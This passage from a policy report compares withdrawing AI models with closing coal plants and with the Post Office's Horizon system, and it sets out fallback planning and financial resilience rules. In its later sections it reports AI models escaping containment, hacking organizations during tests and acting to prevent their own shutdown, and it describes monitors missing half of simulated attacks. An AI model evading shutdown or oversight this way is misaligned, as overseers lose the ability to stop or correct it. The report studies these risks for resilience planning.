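The Pentagon finished well ahead of Saunders's estimate. It may have sped up the certification, and it had begun bringing in other models before the dispute. Michael may also have counted work as moved once a new model was handling it, even if staff hadn't yet rebuilt everything they had lost. He didn't say how he measured the 90 percent.

Michael says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is much faster than either. In the spring a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the models had changed in the meantime. But Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had publicly predicted an easy transition, so he isn't a neutral judge. The Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of error rates before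 and after the change, which is the most important measure for a system that helps choose targets.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the models, but it shows that a substitute's usefulness also depends on how staff can use the model.

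#### Two courts disagreed

The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. A federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. Michael dismissed that ruling in September and said the other case, before the D.C. Circuit, was more important. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

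By then the Pentagon had moved at least nine-tenths of its classified work. If Anthropic had won, it would have regained the right to compete for work that other companies were already doing. The ruling, like the same court's decision on the Campbell coal plant two weeks earlier, came too late to decide what happened in practice.

### The Post Office kept Horizon

With Horizon, unlike the two AI cases, a court examined the software in detail and found serious faults. The owner kept using it anyway.

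Britain's state-owned Post Office has more than 11,000 branches, mostly run by self-employed people called sub-postmasters. From 1999 it made them use Horizon, a till and accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters repay it, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Some went to prison for losses that Horizon had reported in error.

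In December 2019 the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 claimants. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that bugs had created false shortfalls. He thought the version that replaced it in 2010 was somewhat better but still questionable, and the version in use since 2017 was far more reliable. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning the convictions.

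#### Why it stayed in use

The judge had a higher opinion of the current version of Horizon than of earlier ones, which gave the Post Office a reason to keep it, but the Post Office also could not operate without it. Branches needed Horizon to sell stamps, accept parcels, hand out cash, pay bills and do their accounts. Turning it off would have closed the counters, which many older and rural customers rely on for cash. No other system could do the same work, because the Post Office had commissioned Horizon for its own purposes. It had tried to replace Horizon with a system from IBM but gave up several years before the judgment.

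The Post Office could also reduce the harm without removing the software. Most of the damage came from treating Horizon's figures as proof of guilt, and the Post Office had stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters on that evidence by 2015. Restricting how the figures were used prevented the worst injustices far sooner than replacing the software could have, but it didn't fix the accounts. In a 2024 survey for the public inquiry into the scandal, more than half of the sub-postmasters who answered said they had seen unexplained discrepancies since 2020.

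#### What the replacement cost

After the judgment, the Post Office decided to build a new system itself, called New Branch IT, and expected to spend about £180 million. By 2024 the estimate had risen to about £1.1 billion, and completion had been delayed by up to five years. The Post Office then gave up on building its own system and looked for an outside supplier.

Meanwhile the Post Office had to keep extending its contract with Fujitsu, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds a year. That put Fujitsu in much the same position as Talen, the owner of the Brandon Shores coal plant. The public was very angry at both Fujitsu and the Post Office, particularly after a television drama about the scandal in January 2024. That anger helped the victims get their convictions overturned and their compensation paid, but it couldn't produce a working replacement for Horizon, which the branches were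 still using in 2025.

### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for withdrawal | Suspected danger | Contract dispute | Court found it unreliable |
| Time in use beforehand | Three days | Months | 20 years |
| What people had built around it | Very little | Code, agents and targeting workflows | Every branch's tills and accounts |
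| Substitute | Older Claude models and competitors' models, at once | Competitors' models, after certification | None; someone had to build it |
| Notice | Under five hours | Six months | The court set no date |
| Political will | Strong, until Anthropic changed its safeguards | Strong at the top, weak among users | Strong for compensation, weaker for replacement |
| Result | Offline the same day, back after 19 days | Removed in about seven months | Still in use in 2025 |

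Fable 5 was withdrawn the fastest, with the least notice, so notice alone can't explain the difference in speed. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled or rented, and once it had decided to stop, no customer could delay it. At the Pentagon, the users had to remove Claude themselves, and those who liked it could take their time. If Anthropic had cut off the military on February 27, the withdrawal would have been complete that night, and the forces using Claude in Iran would have lost it in the middle of an operation. Allowing six months for the removal avoided that but gave people time to stall.

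Political will seems to have mattered most where a substitute already existed. Hegseth's order succeeded despite resistance from users, at least five months sooner than a contractor had estimated, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models ready to adapt. The British government was under far more public pressure over Horizon but had no comparable product to buy. These are only three cases, and they differ in almost every respect, but they fit the pattern of the coal closures, where Ontario met its deadline only after it had built other power plants.

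AI models should usually be easier to replace than Horizon, because several companies sell models that do similar work. But this advantage disappears if the danger lies in something all the leading models share. Neither AI case tested that, because other models remained available. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, which the company said could find the same vulnerabilities. The Pentagon replaced one leading model with several others.

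The question did come up in June. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading AI models, not just Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases, since every company's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind. Officials acted against one company, so customers everywhere still had a model to use. If they had acted on Jassy's broader worry, no one would have had an equal substitute. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel were in that position, but only for some tasks, and other models were already on the way.

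## Where an AI system differs from a coal plant

An AI model should in several ways be much easier to withdraw than a coal plant, because nobody has to buy land or string cable to replace it. Talen announced in April 2023 that it wanted to close Brandon Shores, and the last power line on PJM's list for Baltimore isn't due until December 2031, while the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. In other ways a model is harder to withdraw, and the danger may also be of a different kind.

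### Stopping a model takes seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for halting the models it runs in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), explains the steps. Monitoring software checks a model's reasoning and actions, and if it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. Whenever a job requests more output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. There is a delay because the servers store permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse every request until it works again.

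On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the company was slow to stop it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

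But coal plants can stop quickly too. A circuit breaker can disconnect a generating unit in a fraction of a second, and difficulty switching them off wasn't why Campbell and Brandon Shores stayed open. Control Room stops research runs, which no hospital or bank depends on. OpenAI says its public services already have their own arrangements for taking a model down. Even if those work just as fast, customers will need a replacement a minute later. A faster switch doesn't reduce C, the loss from doing without the system, in the formula for when a withdrawal is worthwhile.

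Dependence could even make a fast stop harder to build. A switch that blocks all output when the switch itself fails suits a laboratory, but a hospital would object to a model that stopped working whenever the provider's safety software had a fault. The provider would be tempted to let the model keep running during such faults.

Software can be stopped more selectively than a coal plant. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. A plant owner can turn a unit down but can't choose which customers lose its power. Selective stopping helps only if the operator can tell the dangerous uses from the rest, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026 when the government told it to cut off foreign nationals.

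### Other advantages for AI

A rival or earlier model can often take over the work, as happened during that June suspension. The substitute can also run far from its users, since a server in Oregon can answer a question from Maryland almost as quickly as one next door, whereas Baltimore needs power that can reach it. Rivals still need enough spare servers, which they may not have at busy times. The withdrawn model's servers can run something else, while a coal boiler needs an expensive conversion to burn anything but coal.

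Use is also recent. Most organizations have had these models for only a few years, so many of their staff remember doing the work without them. That advantage shrinks as people leave. If 15 percent of the staff are replaced each year, the share who did the job before AI arrived is

0.85⁵ ≈ 44 percent

after five years and about 20 percent after ten, and some of those will be out of practice.

Returning to the old way of working may be difficult even for people who remember it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that removing an AI system seldom restores an organization to its earlier state. Staff may keep using the system's categories and checklists, and its scores stay in the files, where people making later decisions treat them as facts. Frimpong's first example is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped because it marked down women, but he concedes that nobody has shown the tool affected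 Amazon's hiring after it was dropped.

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused. In 2021, after the algorithm had been switched off, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The algorithm wasn't the only cause, because officials had demanded the money back, but switching it off couldn't undo what they had done with its results. Coal plants also leave things behind, such as ash and carbon dioxide. The ash is in a known place, but an organization may have no record of which entries in its files came from a model.

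### Every customer has to switch

Households didn't have to do anything when Ratcliffe, Britain's last coal plant, closed. Electricity from one plant is the same as from another, and the grid operator arranges the replacement for everybody. An AI provider can't do this for its customers, because each one has to change its own software and check that the new model meets its needs. Most of the projects in Kim's study did so only after the old model was no longer available.

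Many customers won't know that they are affected. Suppose a hospital buys software from ten suppliers, and each has a 10 percent chance of using the withdrawn model somewhere in its product. If the suppliers chose independently, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

The hospital's appointment system could stop working when the model is withdrawn, even if the hospital has no contract with the model's developer. The suppliers have suppliers too, so asking the first ten may not be enough to find out whether the hospital depends on the model. PJM, by contrast, has a list of every plant on its network and a model of the lines between them.

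*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a rule for this kind of dependence. If technical or operational dependencies prevent a safe emergency shutdown, the operator must restore the ability to shut down before the AI system may continue any action that affects safety. The rule is sensible if someone notices the problem early. But once a hospital can't safely do without the system, pausing the system's safety-related work amounts to the shutdown that the hospital can't manage. Coal regulators avoid this problem by letting a plant run under a must-run contract while workers build the new lines, though this delays the closure further.

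### Nobody can recall published weights

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such a model "impossible to retract", because the developer cannot centrally monitor how people use, change or share it after the download. Identifying marks hidden in the weights or the model's output may help the developer trace a copy, but they are harder to preserve once other people can alter the model. A closed coal plant, by contrast, stays closed unless its owner spends a lot of money in public view.

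A regulator could still order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running the model. Most law-abiding users would then lose access, including those who depend on the model, but anyone who had kept a copy and had the hardware to run it could continue using it. If the worry is criminal misuse, the withdrawal would remove many of the benefits but fewer of the dangers.

A regulator also gains less by withdrawing a hosted model when similar models have been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones and found the gap shrinking. If a hosted model is dangerous because of what it can do, such as finding flaws in software, withdrawing it may help for only some months, until people can download a similar model. That delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws. If the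 danger is a fault in how that model behaves, published models may not have it, and withdrawal can work much better.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed computer chips that would run only with a valid license. A regulator could then stop a published model by refusing to license the chips it runs on. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need to be hardened against tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. Chips already sold without the license requirement would presumably keep working.

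### When the substitute has the same flaw

The harm from coal comes from the fuel, so a regulator knows before construction that a wind farm won't emit carbon dioxide, whoever builds it. Nobody can be as sure that a second AI model won't share the first one's problems, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had made them, so replacing one leading model with another may leave many of the same mistakes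 in place.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. These models are now old, and their training data may have included some of the answers.

Part of the resemblance may simply reflect hard questions. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on

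20% × 20% = 4 percent

of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 percent of the hard half right. Each still scores 80 percent overall, but both are wrong on

50% × 40% × 40% = 8 percent,

although neither has copied anything from the other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan allowed for difficulty in this way in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the 2025 paper. They found that the apparent similarity shrank greatly and sometimes reversed. But when they examined only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the similarity almost vanished, because the method had classed the models' shared failures as hard questions. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. A comparison among leading models could therefore miss a blind spot that they all share.

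The dispute is about why models fail on the same questions, but a customer choosing a substitute mainly needs to know whether they do. In the example with hard questions, the substitute would also fail on 40 percent of the questions the old model got wrong, which is twice its usual error rate. The hospital should test the substitute on the cases the old model got wrong.

These studies measured wrong answers rather than dangerous behavior, so recent incidents are more relevant. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta's models also reached real organizations during testing. Counting OpenAI, three rival developers have had the same general kind of failure. Their models may share a tendency to do this, or the companies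 may all have built weak test environments. Until someone knows which, moving customers between these companies isn't a reliable way to escape the problem.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

British Foreign Office officials asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. He answered with six properties that contribute to what he calls "un-unpluggability," and enough of any one can make a system hard to unplug.

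| Property | What it means | Counterpart in coal |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | None: a plant takes years to build and has a fixed maximum output |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its harm until late | Only in the past, before the harm was well understood |
| Robustness | Backups keep it going when one part stops | Little: a plant stands on one site |
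| Dependence | Other valuable things would fail along with it | Strong |
| Defense | It can resist removal by force, persuasion or legal protection | Partial: owners and governments can protect a plant |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Little: people decide to build each new plant |

Backups make a system more robust, which can help or hinder a withdrawal. Spare plants on the grid make any one plant easier to close because they maintain the supply of electricity, but extra copies of a dangerous model can keep doing harm after one copy is stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction, and add that stopping one copy ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can stop them too.

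Only people can protect a coal plant from closure, but some AI models have acted in tests to prevent their own shutdown. Today's models also have human defenders, including investors, users attached to them, and governments that want to stay ahead of rivals. For now, these defenders are probably the larger obstacle to withdrawing a model.

Sourbut's list is based on reasoning rather than measurements, but coal plants provide a partial test of it. Of the categories on the list, coal plants have only dependence and human defenders to any great degree, and those two have kept some plants open for years past their planned closing dates. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first obstacle with AI, and he thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. The users who got GPT-4o restored in 2025 fit that prediction well.

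### A steady harm and a sudden one

A coal plant does about the same damage this month as last month, so officials can estimate what a delay will cost. The Ontario Clean Air Alliance calculated that ending coal power in 2010 instead of 2014 would save more than 3,000 lives. If that campaign group was right, each 90 days of delay cost about

3,000 × 90 ÷ (4 × 365) ≈ 185 lives.

Keeping a coal plant open longer does terrible harm, but a short extension does less than a long one. An AI model kept in use for another year might do no harm, or it might cause a disaster in the first week.

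Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance in any 90 days that the flaw causes $100 billion of damage. Withdrawing the model would cost its users $300 million over the same period. The expected damage from a 90-day extension is

5% × 10% × $100 billion = $500 million,

so the regulator should refuse. Yet 199 out of 200 such extensions would end without incident, and the official who granted one would almost always seem to have been right.

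Ninety days without an incident is some evidence that the model is safe, but not much. In this invented case, four such extensions lower the chance of a flaw only from 5 percent to about 3.3 percent, and the expected damage from a fifth is still about $334 million. The seventh extension is the first one worth granting, and only if nobody has given the model new tools or more important work in the meantime.

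A period without detected incidents is even weaker evidence of safety if the monitoring is poor, and an AI system, unlike a coal plant, might evade its monitoring. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, half of them went unnoticed in all ten trials. The monitors reliably caught only eight.

Fear of blame may also affect officials differently. With coal, the sudden disaster is a blackout, which people would blame on whoever closed the plant, so a nervous official grants the extension. With AI, the disaster could come from leaving the system on, which may help explain why the Commerce Department gave Anthropic so little time to deal with the Fable 5 jailbreak. But people had barely begun to use Fable 5, and nobody was likely to die because it had gone offline. Once hospitals rely on a model, withdrawing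 it can also kill people within hours, and those deaths would be easier to trace to the official's decision.

The best argument for keeping Campbell open was that closing a coal plant is hard to undo, but a provider that keeps the weights and enough servers can restore a hosted model within hours. So where users have a tolerable substitute, a regulator in doubt can suspend the model while it is tested, and extend the suspension if the tests take longer than expected. Anthropic improved Fable 5's safeguards during the 19 days it was offline. If Anthropic had instead received a 90-day extension to keep the model running, it would have done the same work while the public was still using the model.

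## How to prepare a fallback that works

A hospital or bank with a tolerable substitute can stop using a suspect AI model while someone investigates it. The substitute has to be prepared while the model is still running well, because it's too late to train staff, sign contracts or search for forgotten software on the day a provider switches the model off.

### Planning for the loss of a model

An organization starts by listing every place where it uses AI. The list has to cover models inside the products it buys, so suppliers must disclose which model they use and report any change. Shelby (2026) notes in the University of Oxford paper *The AI Resilience Gap* that such lists are often incomplete because a team can build a model into its work without registering it. The European Central Bank also advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, according to Paperjam's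 *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

The next step is to rank the AI system's uses by how much harm losing them would cause, and how soon. If a check on drug doses stops, a patient could be hurt within the hour. Clinic letters can wait a few days, and a summary of a staff survey can wait for months. British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance," the maximum tolerable disruption to a service, and a hospital could do the same for each use.

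Each use then needs a named substitute, which might be another model, older software or people. Another model is usually the most convenient, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes central bank research which found that the same AI technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. The most important uses therefore need at least one substitute that isn't a similar model.

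The contract with a backup provider should guarantee a fixed amount of capacity even if all the provider's customers need it at once, and the customer should finish its security checks and data agreements before it needs the service. If people would take over the work instead, the plan has to state who would do it, what they would stop doing and how long they could keep it up.

Those people also have to stay able to do the work. The colonoscopy studies gave only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within months, but regular practice can be cheap. Suppose staff work one shift in 20 without AI, and those shifts are 20 percent slower. The organization loses

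5% × 20% = 1 percent

of its working time. People who learned the job with AI would need more than this, because they would be learning the manual method for the first time.

The organization then rehearses, perhaps by switching the model off in one department for an hour, then everywhere for a day, and later for three days. The longer drills are needed because backlogs and tiredness don't show up in the first hour. Managers should measure how long staff take to get the work under control, how many errors they make, and how many staff have ever taken part in a drill. The model should stay ready to switch back on in case patients are at risk.

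Finally, someone records the test results, who has to fix anything that failed, and when the next test is due. If pharmacists need six hours to take over a check that can safely stop for only one hour, the hospital has to find a faster substitute or rely less on the model.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues that AI rules mostly test whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules test whether a service can continue without it, so a bank can pass the first test and fail the second. Shelby's framework has five steps: map the AI that each service depends on, classify each dependency, set limits for wrong answers as well as for outages, test the fallback, and add up the firm's exposure to each provider. Wrong answers need their own limits because a bank that monitors only outages won't notice a model that is getting worse but still replies on time.

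Shelby calls a dependency substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the firm could return to a reduced or manual service, and irreducible if it has no workable alternative. Combining these classes with the importance of the use gives four tiers.

| Tier | Importance of the use | Alternative | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
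| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced service | Rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure the use doesn't become critical unnoticed |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitor it as usual |

Shelby's central claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control," meaning it gives no protection. Human oversight counts as a control only if the people are on the payroll, still know how to do the work and practice it. Otherwise, Shelby treats the dependency as irreducible, even if the firm's register classifies it differently.

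For example, a bank's customer-service chatbot belongs in Tier 2 if a staffed contact center could take over its work. If the bank cuts the center to save money, the chatbot moves toward Tier 1, although nothing about the AI has changed. If a bank replaced its rule-based payment-monitoring software with a model and discarded the old rules, that model is already in Tier 1. The bank might move it out of Tier 1 by maintaining a set of rules as a backup. Several minor uses can also add up to a serious exposure if one provider supplies them all.

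Shelby is right about unstaffed fallbacks, but staffing them is expensive. Organizations often adopt AI to save on labor, and a real fallback means giving up part of that saving. Applying the framework also requires judgment, because Shelby's cases are invented and the tiers have no numerical thresholds. The framework deals mainly with outages and declining accuracy. A similar model is a good substitute during an outage, but it may be no safer if the provider withdrew the first one as dangerous. A firm should therefore classify its uses again on the assumption that all similar models are unavailable, and some of its Tier 2 uses will probably move to Tier 1.

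### A weaker model on standby

Providers could do part of this work for all their customers at once. Under one proposal, regulators would require a provider to keep a safer, weaker model ready and send requests to it if the main model had to stop. Suppose banks use a leading model to watch for cyberattacks, and its provider gets credible reports that copies of the model are helping an attacker. The provider would warn the banks and move their requests to an older model, with instructions adjusted to suit it. The banks would put human security experts on call to check its work. The provider would restore the main model once it had fixed the fault. Everyone would have agreed on these steps and tested them beforehand.

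This would let customers who haven't prepared keep their software running while they arrange a replacement. Governments already require hospitals to have backup power for much the same reason.

A weaker fallback model may have the same flaw as the main model. Opus 4.8, for example, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A provider should therefore put the fallback through the tests that exposed the main model's flaw before giving it critical work. That could take hours or days, and people or older software would have to do the work in the meantime.

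A second standby from another developer would help, though perhaps not much. Suppose the older model has a 40 percent chance of sharing the flaw and a competitor's model has a 25 percent chance. If these chances are independent, both models have the flaw

40% × 25% = 10 percent

of the time. If the competitor's model has it only in cases where the older one does too, both have it 25 percent of the time. The second standby still reduces the risk from 40 percent, but by much less.

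With automatic switching, software built for the main model might also accept worse answers from the standby without anyone noticing, as when the dog-breed app called every dog a golden retriever. The provider should mark the standby's answers, and a hospital should be able to choose an error message instead for its most critical uses.

Users would probably accept a weaker model for a few days, but they would be less willing to use it for months. Hospital staff who found it too slow might start pasting patients' records into personal accounts with better models. Other customers would move to a competitor, which is a good outcome if the competitor's model is safe. A standby therefore works best for the weeks it takes the provider to repair its model or customers to arrange something better.

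### Paying for capacity that stands idle

Power grids have long paid for capacity that they hope not to use, such as the five coal units Britain kept in reserve in the winter of 2022–23. An AI reserve could work the same way. Take a provider that handles 40 units of work an hour, 8 of them critical. If the standby model needs half as much computing per request, the reserve for critical work takes up servers that could otherwise handle 4 units. Suppose an idle server costs as much as a busy one, and prices simply cover the cost of servers. Spreading the cost over all customers would raise prices by

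4 ÷ 40 = 10 percent,

while charging only the critical users would raise theirs by

4 ÷ 8 = 50 percent.

It seems unfair to make a tutoring company pay for a hospital's protection. Charging for priority also discourages customers from calling ordinary work critical. But a hospital short of money might buy too little protection, so a government may want to pay to protect public services.

The real cost could be much lower, because the standby can usually run on the withdrawn model's servers. A provider needs separate servers if an attacker, or the model itself, may have tampered with the originals. Unlike a coal unit held in reserve, these separate servers can do other work in the meantime, such as research experiments that the provider can interrupt at any time.

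Paying for a reserve doesn't guarantee that it works, as happened in the Baltimore area when one of the Wagner units ran short of permitted operating hours. An AI provider should have to pass unannounced tests under a realistic load before it gets paid for a reserve.

### Thirty days without the model

A hypothetical hospital uses one model to draft 600 clinic and discharge letters a day and to check 2,000 prescriptions for dangerous doses and combinations. The provider withdraws the model for 30 days.

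With the model, a clinician spends 5 minutes checking each letter, or 50 hours a day in all. Writing a letter from scratch takes 15 minutes, so the same 600 letters need 150 hours. The hospital finds 40 hours of overtime a day. After a week it also has temporary staff, who add 30 hours a day. In the first week the staff can write

(50 + 40) × 60 ÷ 15 = 360 letters a day,

and the backlog grows by 240 a day. From day 8 they can write 480, and it grows by 120. By the end of day 30 the backlog is

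(7 × 240) + (23 × 120) = 4,440 letters,

more than a week's normal work. If the model then returns and staff keep up the overtime, they need another nine days or so to clear it. Every 10 hours of daily overtime lost to sickness or exhaustion would add 40 letters a day.

Now suppose the hospital has arranged a weaker standby model that takes two days to switch on. A clinician needs 8 minutes to correct each of its drafts. Correcting 600 letters a day then takes 80 hours, which the normal staff can cover with overtime and have 10 hours to spare. The backlog peaks at 480 letters and is gone by day 9.

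The prescription checks can't wait, because patients need their medicine. With the model, pharmacists review only the 200 prescriptions it flags, which takes 10 hours a day. Checking all 2,000 by hand, at a minute and a half each, would take 50 hours a day. The hospital can move three pharmacists from other work, which brings the total time available to 34 hours a day, enough for 1,360 prescriptions. The other 640 go unchecked every day, or 19,200 over the month.

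If the hospital had kept its old rule-based software, the pharmacists could manage. Suppose the software flags 600 prescriptions, many of them harmless. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each takes 30 hours, and the hospital has 34 hours of pharmacist time. The old software may miss some dangers that the model would have caught, but partly checking every patient's prescriptions is much safer than leaving a third of patients with no check.

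| | No preparation | Prepared fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Letters waiting after 30 days | 4,440 | 0 |
| Extra staff hours for letters, including clearing the backlog | 2,260 | About 980 |
| Unchecked prescriptions | 19,200 | 0, using the old software |

Hospitals may see little reason to prepare if they count only the staff time saved on letters. The standby saves about 1,280 hours in a 30-day withdrawal, but if such a withdrawal has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected saving is only 64 hours a year. A single two-hour drill for 30 people would use 60 of them. The main reason to prepare is the prescription checks. A hospital that planned only for its largest workload could spend its money on the letters and leave a dangerous gap in those checks.

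### What financial rules already require

European Union law already requires banks to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires documented exit plans that are "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically," as quoted by Unified Compliance, a database of legal requirements. This duty covers only services that support critical or important functions, according to Codekeeper's *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy*. The European Union's more detailed *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024) requires firms to test whether their continuity plans can keep those functions going.

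DORA also provides for a transition period in contracts, during which the supplier continues the service so that the customer can leave safely. That suits a bank changing suppliers over price. But if the model is dangerous, the bank needs to stop using it, so its contract should require the supplier to provide a different model during the transition.

Regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, European authorities named 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. To identify them, the authorities started with financial firms' registers of technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Those registers can omit a model built into another company's product.

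OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the 19. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. Designation would let regulators inspect the companies, demand information and make recommendations. Shelby notes that DORA already treats an AI system supporting a financial service as technology like any other, so a bank needs an exit plan now for any such system that supports a critical function.

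Britain has a similar arrangement for "critical third parties," suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle became the first four on July 13, 2026 (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Treasury added five more on November 17, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, yet a survey by two British regulators found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

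The British rules, which the Bank of England (2024) and other regulators issued, include scenario tests and an exercise of the supplier's incident-handling plan. Regulators oversee only the resilience of the services these suppliers provide to finance, so a supplier does well if it restores a service quickly. In a safety withdrawal the service may have to stay off, so the customers' own plans matter more. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) says financial firms must still test their own response to disruption and review their exit arrangements.

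It is unclear whether firms test these plans. Neither European nor British regulators appear to have published figures on how many banks have rehearsed leaving an AI provider. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Many firms have therefore had practice with a supplier's failure, but waiting for a service to return is much easier than replacing it. Shelby suspects that many firms haven't included AI in their resilience planning, because separate teams handle AI governance and continuity and rarely share records. The rules in this section also cover only finance, so they don't require hospitals to prepare, although a hospital's patients could be hurt much sooner than a bank's customers.

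### Repairs after the model has gone

A hospital that switches smoothly to its fallback will still have the old model's work in its files. Frimpong divides what a withdrawn system leaves behind into six kinds of "debris" and gives a question for detecting each.

| Kind of debris | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
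| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairs? |
| Capability | Could staff do the task well without the system? |
| Data | Do the records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working routines still assume the system's output? |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

The Dutch benefits scandal shows how serious the last kind can be. Many of the wrongly accused families fell into debt, and youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021.

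Frimpong proposes that an organization first decide what should trigger a withdrawal and save the system's outputs and decision logs. It would then review incidents, look for contaminated data, and check whether its routines and staff skills have changed. It would also give people a way to challenge past decisions, name an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and make the corrections.

Saving the evidence has to be part of the original plan, because some of the logs may be on the provider's servers. Staff should also label each record with the model that helped write it. The hospital in the example produces

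600 × 365 = 219,000 letters a year,

and rechecking them all at 5 minutes each would take 18,250 hours. If labels show that the faulty version drafted only a tenth of them, the job falls to 1,825 hours. Doctors could start with patients who are still taking medicine that a letter recommended. If the provider later restores the model, staff can keep working without it for a while and compare its answers with their own before relying on it again.

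Nobody has tested Frimpong's procedure in a real withdrawal, and few organizations are likely to adopt it voluntarily. They would have to document their own failures and name someone responsible, which could help people sue them, while competitors that kept quiet would avoid that risk. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or large customers to require the procedure and suggests legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation. That protection should be narrow: it could shield a pharmacist who reports that the model missed a dangerous dose, but it shouldn't stop the patient from claiming compensation from the hospital.

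## How to commit in advance to a withdrawal

A prepared fallback makes it easier to stop using an unsafe AI model, but somebody still has to order the withdrawal. A government or company can set the conditions for that order years ahead, while few people rely on the model and nobody is asking for an exception. A retirement trigger is a condition that starts the withdrawal once it is met. Coal laws contain several triggers, and some have worked much better than others.

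### Why the promise is hard to keep

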